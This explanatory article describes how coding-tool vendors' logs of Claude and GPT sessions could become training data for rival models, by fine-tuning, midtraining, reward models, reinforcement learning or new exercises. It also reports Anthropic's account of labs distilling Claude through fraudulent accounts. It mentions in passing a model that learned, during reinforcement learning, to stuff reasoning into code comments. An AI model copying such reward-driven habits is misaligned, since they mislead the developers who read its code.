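# Coding sessions run on Claude and GPT as training data for rival models

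## How a coding tool comes to hold another company's model outputs

A coding agent is a program that takes a request in plain language, such as "fix this failing test", and carries it out by reading files, editing them and running commands in a software project. A large language model chooses each step. The company that sells the agent often rents access to that model from another company. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, have both run on the AI company Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models. A company that trains a model and rents out access to it, like Anthropic or OpenAI, is a *provider*. A company that sells a coding tool running on one or more providers' models, like Cursor, is a *vendor*.

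Some vendors also train their own models, which requires examples of good programming work. Their servers already hold many such examples, a large share of them written by Claude or GPT. Training on these records can transfer the abilities of a provider's model to a competitor's, even if nobody queried the provider's model for that purpose. Providers' terms forbid customers from training competing models on their outputs, so this training may breach a vendor's contract.

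### From a request to a finished edit

The developer's own words are a tiny part of what reaches the model. Around the model sits a *harness*, the software that supplies its instructions, tools and context, and the harness writes nearly all of the prompt. Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, intercepted the first request that each of 1,886 releases of five coding agents sent to its model. In a recent release of Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent, the user's sentence made up 0.03% of the request. Definitions of 20 tools filled 57,346 of its 74,078 characters, and the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top, another 13%. (The test prompt was only 21 characters long and the project folder was empty, so the share would be somewhat different in real work.)

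Vendors also add material from the project. According to Heule and Katz's *Continually improving our agent harness*, Cursor's prompt includes the operating system, the state of the version-control system and the files the developer has recently viewed, and the model fetches anything else it needs while it works. All of this goes through the vendor's servers. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, this is true even when developers use their own access key and pay a provider directly, because Cursor does its "final prompt building" on its servers.

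The provider's model then replies, but it cannot open a file or run a test. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out, it can only emit a structured request, known as a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments. The harness runs the tool and sends a new request containing the earlier messages, the model's reply and the tool's result. The model answers that, and the loop goes round until a reply arrives with no further call in it. (A few tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's machines instead, though the reply still shows the customer what ran and what came back.)

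The vendor therefore has to handle the provider's *output*, which is all the text, code and tool calls the model generates, because the tool would have nothing to execute without it. Each request repeats the conversation so far, so the last request of a job contains a nearly complete transcript, which the vendor can log with no special effort.

### A payment test in twelve steps

An invented case makes this concrete. An online shop has a test which checks that a $19.99 purchase charges the customer 1,999 cents. It has started to fail, and a developer types: "The payment test has been failing since yesterday's merge. Please fix it." The developer's tool comes from a vendor and runs on Claude, which goes through these steps:

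1. Runs the failing test. The charge comes to 1,998 cents.
2. Opens the test file to see which function converts dollars into cents.
3. Searches the project for that function.
4. Opens the file that contains it. The function multiplies the price by 100 and drops everything after the decimal point. Computers store 19.99 × 100 as a hair less than 1,999, so a cent disappears.
5. Edits the function so that it always rounds up.
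6. Runs the payment test again. It passes.
7. Runs the project's whole test suite. A refund test now fails, because $1.10 comes out as 111 cents.
8. Undoes the edit.
9. Opens the settings file to see how the refund tests reach the payment service. A key to the live service is sitting next to the test key. Claude does not use it.
10. Rewrites the function with exact decimal arithmetic.
11. Runs the whole suite. Everything passes.
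12. Reports to the developer: the cause, the change, the first attempt that broke refunds, and the live key in the settings file.

The developer reads the change, accepts it, renames one variable and moves on to the next job.

The record from the request to the renamed variable is a *session*. The sequence of Claude's actions and the results it saw is a *trajectory*. The first eleven steps are tool calls, and the twelfth is plain text, which ends the loop. Real sessions tend to be longer, averaging 45.6 tool calls in a large collection of GitHub logs described below.

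The finished code would not show the detour in steps 5 to 8. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar toy case, in which an agent makes a broad patch, sees it break something else, rolls it back and tries a local fix. The survey separates details peculiar to that repository from habits another agent could reuse: reproducing the failure first, keeping edits local, running the full suite after the targeted test, and rolling back when something breaks. These habits are plain in the trajectory but hard to infer from the final edit.

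### What the log holds afterwards

A vendor that keeps everything from the payment session ends up with a document of mixed authorship.

| In the log | Where it came from | In the payment session |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The developer | "The payment test has been failing…" |
| Instructions and tool definitions | The vendor | The harness's standing text |
| Context files | The developer's project | The test, the function, the settings |
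| Messages, and sometimes reasoning | The provider's model | The report in step 12 |
| Tool calls | The provider's model | Steps 1 to 11 |
| Tool and test results | The machine running the code | 1,998 cents; the broken refund |
| The edit | The provider's model | The decimal arithmetic |
| Reaction | The developer | Accepts, renames a variable |
| Name of the model | The provider's reply | A version of Claude |

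GitHub runs a service on which agents work in the cloud, and it makes their logs public for public projects. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) covers 635,886 sessions from 40,565 popular repositories, dated May 2025 to September 2026. The data include the prompts, the reasoning text, and each tool call with its arguments and result. Nearly all of the sessions ran on GitHub's own Copilot agent, but Claude was the model in 56.4% of them and GPT in 17.5%. Microsoft's MAI models accounted for 0.1% or less, and another quarter of the sessions have no model listed. At least on this service, most of the logged sessions used other companies' models. Richards and colleagues have put the collection online under an open licence, so companies other than GitHub could also learn from it.

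Some rows of the table are less reliable than they look. Models often write out intermediate reasoning before they act, but when Anthropic returns this as a summary, the log will contain only the summary. Every reply includes the model's name, as a sample in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* shows, but Cursor lets a developer switch models partway through a conversation, so one session may contain the work of two providers. Authorship labels can also mislead. Paixão and colleagues found that the harnesses of two agents, Gemini CLI and Qwen Code, sometimes insert the line "Got it. Thanks for the context!" as if the model had written it.

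Only a tool with real users can collect developers' reactions to a model's output. JetBrains, which makes code editors, says it collects edit history, prompts and responses because they show where the AI succeeds or fails on real tasks, while anonymous usage statistics show only how people use a feature. Heule and Katz report that Cursor measures reactions in two ways. It tracks what fraction of the agent's code is still in the project after fixed intervals, which it calls the "Keep Rate". It also has a language model read the developer's next message to judge whether they were satisfied. A developer who moves on to another feature probably was, while one who pastes in an error trace was not.

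Coding session logs contain many user reactions, which makes them much more informative than finished code alone. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions, about 69% of them from Claude Code, from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, and in a further 45.7% they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. They committed about 59% of the code that agents wrote. These users are early adopters working in public, and company programmers may behave differently.

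Whether a vendor may train on its logs depends partly on its terms with its own users. Cursor does not train on the data of customers who switch on its Privacy Mode. For everyone else, it reserves the right to store and train on codebase data, prompts, editor actions, code snippets and "other code data and actions". That list does not name the model's replies, but the last item is broad enough to cover the edits they contained. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has used interaction data from its individual Copilot plans for training unless the user opts out, and its list explicitly includes outputs that the user accepted or modified. Business and Enterprise customers are exempt. GitHub's announcement does not distinguish between outputs from Microsoft's models and outputs from Claude or GPT, so it is unclear whether GitHub filters out the latter before training.

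### Teachers and students

*Distillation* means training one model, the *student*, on the output of another, the *teacher*. If the vendor trained its own model on the payment session, Claude would be the teacher and the vendor's model the student. Older forms of distillation used the teacher's internal probabilities for each possible next word, which a customer of Claude normally cannot see. Luo and colleagues point out that generated text is enough, and the log contains that text.

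The vendor would start with a *base model*, one that has already been trained, and train it further. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to reproduce examples. Shown the payment session up to the end of step 7, it would learn to make "undo the edit" a likely next move. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts a task itself, and training adjusts it towards attempts that score well, such as those after which the whole test suite passes. The vendor can use a log for either method, though reinforcement learning may need only the task and the tests from it and none of Claude's words.

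Providers also give their models *safety training*, which teaches them to refuse harmful requests, respect limits and report honestly. Leaving the live payment key alone in step 9 and admitting in step 12 that the first fix had failed are small examples of this behaviour. A student model that learns to program from such sessions may or may not pick up this behaviour as well.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" that leading AI companies routinely use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. In the same announcement, Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. By Anthropic's count, they generated over 16 million exchanges through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of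 these exchanges, aimed at agentic coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

In *direct distillation*, someone queries a model to collect its answers for training. *Indirect distillation* reuses answers that the model generated to serve users. In the payment session, Claude took twelve steps to fix a developer's test, and it would have produced the same steps if nobody had ever thought of training on them. A company that keeps such a session can decide to train on it months later without sending the provider any additional queries.

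The source of the prompts makes little difference to the student model. Luo and colleagues define agent distillation by whether knowledge from an identifiable teacher persists in the student after the teacher is gone, regardless of where the prompts came from. The source does matter a good deal to the provider. Anthropic lists the signs of a harvesting campaign as massive volume in a few narrow areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content that matches what is most valuable for training. A vendor's ordinary traffic may be massive, but it comes from thousands of developers asking for whatever they need. The vendor cannot choose the questions, but it gets real tasks and developers' real reactions, along with answers it had to buy anyway.

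The two can overlap. Suppose the vendor took the payment bug from its log and sent it to Claude fifty more times to collect alternative repairs, with no developer waiting for any of them. Those fifty answers would be direct distillation, even though the task came from the log.

### Customer and competitor

A coding tool vendor is first a valued customer of the company whose models it uses. OpenAI supplied Cursor for nearly four years under a custom contract. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, from August 2026, OpenAI praised Cursor's team but gave notice that it would end the supply, saying it doubted that the new owner would keep to OpenAI's terms.

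But model providers now sell their own coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. A coding tool vendor therefore buys its models from companies that compete with it for the same developers. Those companies can also undercut it on price. The Decoder reported that a $200 monthly subscription to Claude Code may consume up to $5,000 worth of computing, and observed that hardly any margin remains for a company whose supplier is pursuing the same customers.

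The Information put Cursor's gross margin at minus 23% for the quarter ending in January 2026 because of high computing costs. This means Cursor spent about $1.23 on delivering its service for every dollar it took in, even as revenue grew fast. Running its own model can lower those costs. In March 2026 Cursor charged $0.50 per million input tokens (the word fragments in which models read text) for its in-house model Composer 2, against $5.00 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $2.50 for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Cursor takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Composer 2*. Those are prices to developers, not Cursor's costs, but The Decoder also says an earlier version was much cheaper for Cursor to run than Anthropic's large models were to buy. Input is a large expense for coding tools because the harness resends the whole conversation at every step.

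The vendor has a strong reason to train a replacement for the model it rents, and its logs contain long records of that model doing the job. The Decoder reports that about 20 researchers at Cursor work on the in-house models. They start from open base models and train them further with reinforcement learning and "proprietary data", which could mean the developers' half of a session, Claude's half, or both.

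## How a logged session becomes training data

A vendor can train on the payment session in five ways. They differ in how much of Claude's behaviour reaches the vendor's model, from every command Claude ran to almost nothing.

| Route | What it takes from the payment session | Whose actions the student learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | All twelve steps | Claude's |
| Continued pretraining | The same steps, among perhaps a million other sessions | Claude's |
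| Reward model | Which edit the developer accepted | Its own, scored by predicted approval |
| Reinforcement learning on the request | The request, the project and its tests | Its own, scored by the tests |
| New tasks and tests | The bug, as a pattern for exercises | Its own, scored by the new tests |

### Copying the steps

Supervised fine-tuning on long teacher trajectories is the dominant way to teach open models to investigate and repair software, according to *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026). At each point in the log, the training software computes how likely the student was to do what Claude did next. The quantity it tries to shrink is the imitation loss:

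$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

- $t$ numbers the entries in the log, in order.
- $a_t$ is the entry itself, such as undoing the edit in step 8.
- $h_t$ is the history, meaning everything in the log before that entry.
- $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability that the student gives to the entry after reading the history. The $\theta$ stands for the student's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
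- $m_t$ is the mask, which is 1 if the teacher wrote the entry and 0 if anyone or anything else did.

Suppose the student has read the session up to the broken refund test and gives "undo the edit" a 5% chance. That entry adds 3.0 to the loss. If training raises the chance to 60%, it adds only 0.5. (Models write one token at a time, so in practice the software adds up the loss over all the tokens in an action.)

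In the payment session, the mask is 1 for Claude's eleven tool calls and its final report, and 0 for everything else. The student still reads the rest as part of the history. *Davinci-Tool* (2026), which trained a tool-using model on 30,395 demonstrations, uses the same masking. Without a mask, the student would also learn to write "the charge comes to 1,998 cents" itself instead of running the test to find out. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) found that training on tool responses as well made the final model worse.

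The session also has to be converted into the student model's format, because models differ in how they format messages and tool calls and in how they split text into tokens. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, describes converting Claude trajectories as "mechanical but unforgiving".

Training a small model on a larger model's trajectories can improve it considerably. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small open models this way and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues, of which they could run 466. A model resolves an issue if its fix passes the project's tests. The model with 8 billion parameters went from resolving 7.7% of issues to 23.4%, and the one with 4 billion went from 11.2% to 22.9%. Part of the gain came from submitting more fixes. The smaller model submitted one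 for only about half of the issues before training and for nearly all of them afterwards.

### Choosing what to copy

Not every session is worth copying, so the usual method is to keep only the trajectories that succeeded, which is called rejection sampling fine-tuning. *OriGent* (2026), which trains agents for hardware design, kept 8,447 attempts by a DeepSeek model whose final changes passed both the tests for the task and the tests for everything else. The payment session would pass this filter because the whole test suite passes in step 11. Many real sessions have no such suite, so a vendor would have to rely on weaker evidence, such as whether the developer kept the code. Keeping only successful sessions also removes those in which the model rightly declined to continue, which can affect the student's safety training.

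Success is a crude test of an attempt's quality, because an agent can work badly and still pass. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng et al., 2025) found successful attempts in which the model had repeated an identical action three times running, or read files in chunks twenty or more times in a row. These made up only 3.6% of the attempts in the paper's larger experiment, but leaving them in the training data lowered the student model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 40.0% to 36.4%.

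Filtering also discards a lot of data, especially from hard tasks, which fail more often. The remaining data therefore lean towards easy tasks, a problem that *LLM4Cov* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. The discarded attempts may contain a good deal of competent searching and testing before they go wrong.

Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues tried to rescue those parts in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026). They started from a public collection of about 25,000 coding trajectories, 61% of which had failed, and sampled 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures. Claude Sonnet 4 then read each failed trajectory and labelled every step as good, unnecessary or harmful, which cost $660 in total. The training software set the mask to 0 on the harmful steps but left them in the history. In the payment session, this would mean masking step 5, where Claude makes the function always round up. The student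 would not be trained to make that edit, but the edit and the refund test it broke would stay in its context, so it would learn to undo the mistake.

The student was an open model with 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Coder. Slinko and colleagues ran each version seven times on SWE-bench Verified:

| Training data | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None (the base model) | 7.0% |
| All 10,000 trajectories, unmasked | 28.5% |
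| The 5,000 successes only | 30.9% |
| The successes, plus the failures with harmful steps masked | 32.2% |

Masking gave a small gain of 1.3 points over training on successes alone (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3). Two models trained identically except for the random seed differed by 1.1 points on average, so I would not rely on the exact size of the gain. A second comparison, on the failures alone, used several training runs and also favoured masking, by 1.1 points.

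In a test on 444 steps that people had labelled, the critic caught only 28% of the harmful ones, and 60% of the steps it flagged as harmful were harmful. Applying the critic to the successful trajectories as well lowered the score to 29.4%.

Students trained only on failed trajectories, with nothing masked, still resolved 28.5% of issues, compared with 7.0% for the base model. Most of the improvement was therefore available from sessions in which the teacher never solved the task. A vendor that deleted every successful Claude session from a large archive could still acquire much of the skill by training on the rest.

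*OriGent* masks malformed tool calls and overlong reasoning, but not steps that lead to a failed compilation or simulation, because the student should learn to diagnose those failures. Luo and colleagues likewise point out in their survey of agent distillation that a collection of clean successes may contain no examples of recovering from errors.

### Logs in bulk

Fine-tuning uses thousands of selected trajectories. The same loss also works at an earlier stage, on far more data and with less selection. Developers call this stage continued pretraining or *midtraining*, and it comes between the initial training on general text and the final fine-tuning.

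Singhal and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA published a detailed recipe for their training data, most of which is ordinary software material such as code repositories, proposed changes and build logs. Agent trajectories make up 10%, with over a million of them containing 30 million tool calls and about 39 billion tokens. They come from more than ten harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, though the harness alone does not establish which model was running in it. The team uses the best trajectories for fine-tuning and the rest, including those from older teacher models, for midtraining.

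To measure what the trajectories contributed, the team midtrained one model on the full mixture and another on the mixture without them, then fine-tuned both the same way. On SWE-bench Verified, a model with no midtraining scored 59.7%, the one midtrained without trajectories scored 60.5%, and the one midtrained with them scored 63.5%. The trajectories made up a tenth of the data but produced most of the gain. The team still limits them to 10–15% of the mixture, because too many early in training can reduce how much a model gains from reinforcement learning later.

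The payment session would be such a small part of the midtraining data that its effect on the student would be tiny and impossible to pick out, but the student would still be learning to predict Claude's actions. Session logs also suit midtraining well. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) argues that midtraining data should preserve everything an agent sees as it works, and accepts only trajectories from real development environments. A vendor's logs already meet that standard. *SWE-Universe* (2026) reports that a Qwen model's scores rose steadily during midtraining on a very large set of trajectories.

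Companies without a coding tool can get some of this material too. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) gathered 14,789 sessions by searching GitHub for chat histories that one logging tool had saved in public projects.

### Learning from approval

A vendor can also ignore how Claude worked and train on what developers thought of the result. This takes a *reward model*, a separate model that reads a request and an answer and returns a score. The standard way to fit one is the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other:

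$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}}$$

Here $x$ is the request with its context, $A$ and $B$ are two answers to it, $A \succ B$ means that the developer prefers $A$, and $r$ is the score from the reward model. If $A$ scores 2 and $B$ scores 0.5, the formula gives an 82% chance that the developer prefers $A$. Training adjusts the scores so that the choices developers made become more probable. Only the difference between the scores affects the probability, so anything that raises both equally, such as an easy task, has no effect.

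In the payment session, the obvious preference pair is the edit that always rounds up and the edit that uses decimal arithmetic. Claude undid the first on its own and the developer never compared the two, so the preference comes from the refund test. The pair would be cleaner if the developer had rejected one fix and accepted another. A single accepted edit doesn't form a pair, but a vendor can still use it to train a model to predict whether developers will accept a given edit.

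The vendor's model then writes its own answers, and reinforcement learning pushes it towards those with high scores. Claude's edits serve only as examples to be judged, so the model can learn to write the kind of code that developers accepted from Claude without having to reproduce any of it. Direct preference optimisation is a shortcut that skips the reward model and trains the vendor's model on the pairs themselves, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. If Claude wrote the preferred answer, the vendor's model is again learning Claude's text.

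Developers' approval is an imperfect guide to code quality. Baumann and colleagues found that the agent-written code developers chose to commit introduced more security vulnerabilities than code written by humans. A reward model trained on such choices would not penalize the same flaws.

### The same request, attempted afresh

Now suppose the vendor deletes everything Claude did and keeps only the developer's request, the project as it stood at that moment, and the tests. Its own model tries to fix the payment bug eight times. Two attempts pass the whole suite and score 1, and the other six score 0. The average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above it and each failure 0.25 below. Reinforcement learning uses those differences as weights:

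$$L_{\text{RL}} = -\sum_t A_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

This looks like the imitation loss with $A_t$, the *advantage*, in place of the mask. The important change is in where $a_t$ and $h_t$ come from. In imitation they are the teacher's actions and the situations the teacher met. Here they are the student's own. Actions from a successful attempt become more likely, those from a failed one less likely, and no action of Claude's appears anywhere in the sum. (Real systems add refinements, but this is the core of it.)

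A vendor cannot simply feed Claude's trajectories into this second formula. *What Broke & Why* calls that a trap, because common versions of the method rely on the trajectories coming from the model being trained.

This route requires the student to succeed at least some of the time. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, reinforcement learning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score only from 7.7% to 8.2%, while imitation raised it to 23.4%. The comparison isn't quite fair, since reinforcement learning used 293 tasks and imitation used 2,338. But the result fits the common practice of imitating first and using reinforcement learning afterwards, as *OriGent* does. A vendor that follows this order with Claude's sessions trains the student to copy Claude's behaviour before the student starts making its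 own attempts.

Longer sessions are also harder to use, because a developer's second message responds to what Claude just did and may make no sense as a reply to the student model. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) deals with this by using a recorded session to build a simulated user, who responds to whatever a different agent does. It is meant to help developers choose between agents, but a vendor could use the same technique for training. In a study with 16 users, 12 learned from the replays that a smaller and cheaper model would have been enough for their session, which a vendor would find useful to know about its own model.

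### Exercises built from sessions

A session can also supply the idea for a new exercise, one that no developer requested and Claude never worked on. For example, a vendor might take another project that handles money, plant the rounding bug from the payment session in its tax calculation, and write a test that catches it.

An exercise needs a starting state, a description of the problem and an automatic check. The original session helps with the check, because a good test should fail on the code as it was before the session and pass on the finished version. The payment session also includes a third version, the one that always rounds up, which fixes the payment but breaks the refund, so the tests should fail on it too.

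Here the student may see nothing Claude wrote, but Claude's accepted fix still helps decide what counts as correct and shows that the task is solvable. If Claude also wrote some of the tests, the student's reward depends directly on Claude's text, even though the student never imitates it.

### What the log leaves out

The routes that copy Claude's actions can only copy what is in the log, and the log has large gaps, most obviously Claude's reasoning. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, no setting returns the raw reasoning. Customers can request a summary, which a different model writes, but Claude 5 and later models return no reasoning text by default. The full reasoning arrives encrypted so that the harness can send it back with the next request, but the vendor can't read it. OpenAI also hides its models' reasoning tokens from customers and passes them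 along encrypted.

In the payment session, the log might show the refund test failing and Claude undoing its edit, but not why Claude then chose decimal arithmetic. Missing reasoning can make a log less useful for training another model. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) trained a small open model to operate websites, using 2,322 successful trajectories from Google's Gemini 3 Pro that included written reasoning. The small model's success rate rose from 31.0% to 41.5%. When they removed the reasoning from the training data, it reached only 33.6%, so three quarters of the gain disappeared. The loss could be smaller in programming, where edits and test results may reveal more of the reasoning than clicks on a website do.

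Hiding a teacher model's reasoning does not fully protect it. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) found that student models improved substantially when they trained on reconstructions of that reasoning.

The log also lacks the teacher's probabilities. At step 8, Claude may have given undoing the edit a 70% chance and patching the refund code 25%, but the log records only that it undid the edit. With the full set of probabilities, a student could learn that patching the code was also reasonable and that deleting the refund test was not, which it can't learn from a single choice. A vendor can partly make up for this by collecting many sessions, since those with similar situations will show the alternatives in rough proportion to their probabilities.

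### How small errors compound

The last gap, which is harder to fill, is that Claude's logs cover only the situations Claude got into. Suppose the student, working on the payment bug, edits the wrong function at step 4. If no logged session shows Claude recovering from that mistake, the student's next choice is less reliable, and a further mistake puts it in a situation even less like those in the logs.

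This matters more in long tasks. Suppose the student makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each of $T$ steps. If it always recovers at once, the expected number of wrong steps is $\varepsilon T$. In the worst case, it never recovers, so every step after the first mistake is also wrong. The expected number can then be as high as $\varepsilon T(T+1)/2$, which grows with the square of the task's length.

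| Length of task, with a 1% chance of a slip | Immediate recovery | No recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 12 steps, like the payment session | 0.12 wrong steps | up to 0.8 |
| 46 steps, about the average in GitHub's logs | 0.46 wrong steps | up to 10.8 |

Real students fall somewhere between the two columns. To measure the drift, Lauffer and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and students fine-tuned on its trajectories 50 times each on ten tasks, then compared their histories turn by turn. The gap between students and teacher narrowed slightly until about turn 10, widened sharply until turn 30 and kept growing after that, even though the students had been trained on Claude's work.

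The classic remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation), a 2011 algorithm. The student does some of the work, the teacher shows what it would have done in each situation that arises, and the student trains on those answers. In theory, errors then grow in proportion to the length of the task rather than its square. Li and colleagues adapted DAgger to coding agents by having the student and teacher take turns at random, with the teacher taking fewer turns as training went on. Their larger student resolved 29.8% of issues, compared with 23.4% with plain imitation.

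They also tried a method in which the student works alone and the teacher's probabilities grade every token. It reached 26.2%. DAgger did better without using any probabilities, which suggests that a vendor loses more from the absence of guidance in its own model's situations than from the absence of Claude's probabilities. (Both students were small, and the teacher was an open model, so the balance could differ with Claude.)

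Lauffer and colleagues used a simpler version with Claude as the teacher. The student started a task, and Claude took over at a random point and finished it. A student trained on 961 of these trajectories and 961 ordinary ones solved 23 more of the 500 issues than one trained on 2,000 ordinary ones.

Old logs don't normally show Claude responding to the student model's mistakes, so a vendor that wanted such data would have to send Claude new requests for the purpose, which is direct distillation. Tools like Cursor that let developers change models partway through a conversation may be an exception. When a developer gives up on the vendor's own model and switches to Claude, the log records that model getting stuck and Claude taking over, which is the kind of trajectory that Lauffer and colleagues had to construct.

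### Code that arrives without a log

Claude's work can also reach a rival model even if nobody kept the session. Once the developer in the example commits the payment fix, the decimal arithmetic is part of the shop's code. If the project is public, anyone who gathers code for training may collect the fix too.

Singhal and colleagues assembled 12.1 million merged changes from public GitHub projects with at least ten stars. These changes made up about 41% of their midtraining data, four times the share of agent trajectories. Claude or GPT now writes an unknown share of such changes. In 41% of the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, agents wrote virtually all of the committed code.

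A session records detours and checks that finished code lacks. The comparison by Singhal and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much these matter. Their ordinary software data added less than a point on SWE-bench Verified, and the much smaller set of trajectories added another three points.

It is doubtful whether this should count as distillation, because Luo and colleagues require an identifiable teacher, and merged code often carries no sign of whether a model wrote it, or which one. A company may therefore train on a competitor's outputs without knowing it, and a student model that writes like Claude could have learned some of that style from public code.

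## What vendors have disclosed about their own models

Cursor, Windsurf and GitHub sell coding tools that run on Claude and GPT, and all three also offer models that they or their parent companies trained. Their technical reports, model cards and privacy terms show whose actions a model learned from at some stages of training but not at others. No company states in the documents described here that it trained on replies from Claude or GPT. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, has gone furthest in stating that it did not.

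### Cursor's Composer 2

Composer 2, from March 2026, is the best documented of these models. Cursor built it on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, with 32 billion active for each token. Anthropic accuses Moonshot of distilling Claude, so Composer 2 may have inherited some of Claude's behavior from Kimi, independently of Cursor's logs.

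Cursor chose Kimi over two other open models, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5, partly because of its score on a test called FreshBench. Cursor built the test by searching the logs of earlier Composer models for moments when the model had to read a library's source code or look something up on the web, and turning these into questions. Kimi answered 83.2% of them correctly, GLM-5 79.2% and DeepSeek 68.9%. Cursor therefore mines its agent logs, though in this case the logs came from its own models and it used them to build a test.

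Training then went through four stages:

1. Continued pretraining on sequences of 32,000 tokens, which took most of the computing before reinforcement learning.
2. A shorter run on sequences of 256,000 tokens, so that the model could handle long contexts.
3. A short round of supervised fine-tuning on "targeted coding tasks".
4. Reinforcement learning on a large set of coding tasks.

The Cursor team describes the pretraining data only as a large "code-dominated data mix". It does not name the sources of that mix or say who or what wrote the fine-tuning examples. This gap matters because a model imitates its data in the first three stages. If Cursor used sessions that Claude had answered, its model would have learned to imitate Claude's actions in those stages. The data could also consist entirely of public code and examples written by people or by Cursor's earlier models.

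These early stages affect the finished agent. In a trial on a smaller Qwen model, Cursor gave three copies different amounts of continued pretraining, then fine-tuned each and applied the same reinforcement learning. The copies that were better at predicting Cursor's own code later earned higher rewards.

The report has much more detail on reinforcement learning. Composer attempts tasks in simulated Cursor sessions, with the real product's tools and a shadow copy of its servers. Cursor rewards code that is correct, succinct and in line with good engineering practice, and adds smaller rewards and penalties for behavior. For example, the model loses points for writing a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. At one point it began putting long chains of reasoning into code comments, the kind of habit Cursor corrects with an extra reward.

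None of this requires anything that Claude wrote, but it is unclear where the tasks came from. The Cursor team writes that it created a set of problems that "reflects the most common use cases". It could hardly know the most common uses without looking at Cursor's logs, so it probably used the logs to set at least the proportions of different kinds of task. It is unknown whether individual tasks are requests that users typed. Cursor never trains on the same prompt twice, so it needed a great many prompts. Its logs and synthetic tasks could each have supplied plenty, and Cursor did use synthetic tasks.

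Cursor has disclosed more about its test set, CursorBench, which consists of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. The median task description is 390 characters long, and the median solution changes 181 lines. In two public benchmarks Cursor used for comparison, the descriptions are three to eight times as long and the solutions change 7 to 10 lines. In one CursorBench task, the developer complains in a sentence or two that a job is marked as failed even though its second and third attempts succeeded. The agent has to trace this to a bug in a build tool, using server logs that also contain unrelated warnings. A vendor could make training tasks from users' sessions in a similar way, but Cursor describes this process only for its test set.

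Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, compared with 36.0% for Kimi K2.5, 58.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 63.9% for GPT-5.4. Its gain over Kimi was smaller on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public set of GitHub issues in several programming languages. Composer 2 scored 73.7% on that benchmark, while Kimi scored 65.1% in Cursor's harness and 73.0% in Moonshot's own measurement. Composer 2 therefore improved most on work that resembles Cursor's sessions. Either practice in simulated sessions or imitation of real ones would produce this pattern, so the cause cannot be determined from the scores.

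### Composer 2.5 and the hinted teacher

Composer 2.5 starts from the same Kimi checkpoint. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a new training method that is a form of distillation, but the teacher is Composer itself with a hint added to its context.

The method addresses a weakness of reinforcement learning. A long attempt may contain hundreds of tool calls and receive a single score at the end. If the model calls a tool that does not exist, it gets an error message, tries something else and may still finish the task. One bad call barely changes the final score, so the model learns little from it.

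Cursor therefore goes back to the point of the mistake and inserts a short hint, such as a reminder of which tools are available. The model with the hint gives different probabilities to the possible next actions, and training moves the model without the hint towards them. Cursor does not publish its exact formula, but the usual one for this kind of training is

$$L_{\text{hint}} = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid h_t)\,\log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid h_t)}{\pi_T(a \mid h_t, g)}$$

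Here $h_t$ is the history up to the mistake, $g$ is the hint, $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_T$ is the same model acting as teacher. The sum runs over every action $a$ the model might take next. The result is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when student and teacher agree completely.

Imagine Composer at step 3 of the payment session, about to search the project for the function that converts dollars into cents (the numbers are invented):

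| Next action | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Call a search tool that does not exist | 40% | 2% |
| Call the real search tool | 50% | 88% |
| Anything else | 10% | 10% |

The loss is 0.92, and it falls to 0.08 if training moves the student's probabilities to 10%, 80% and 10%. Cursor applies this loss only to the turn with the mistake, while the ordinary reward still covers the whole attempt. It used the method for coding style and communication as well as for tool errors.

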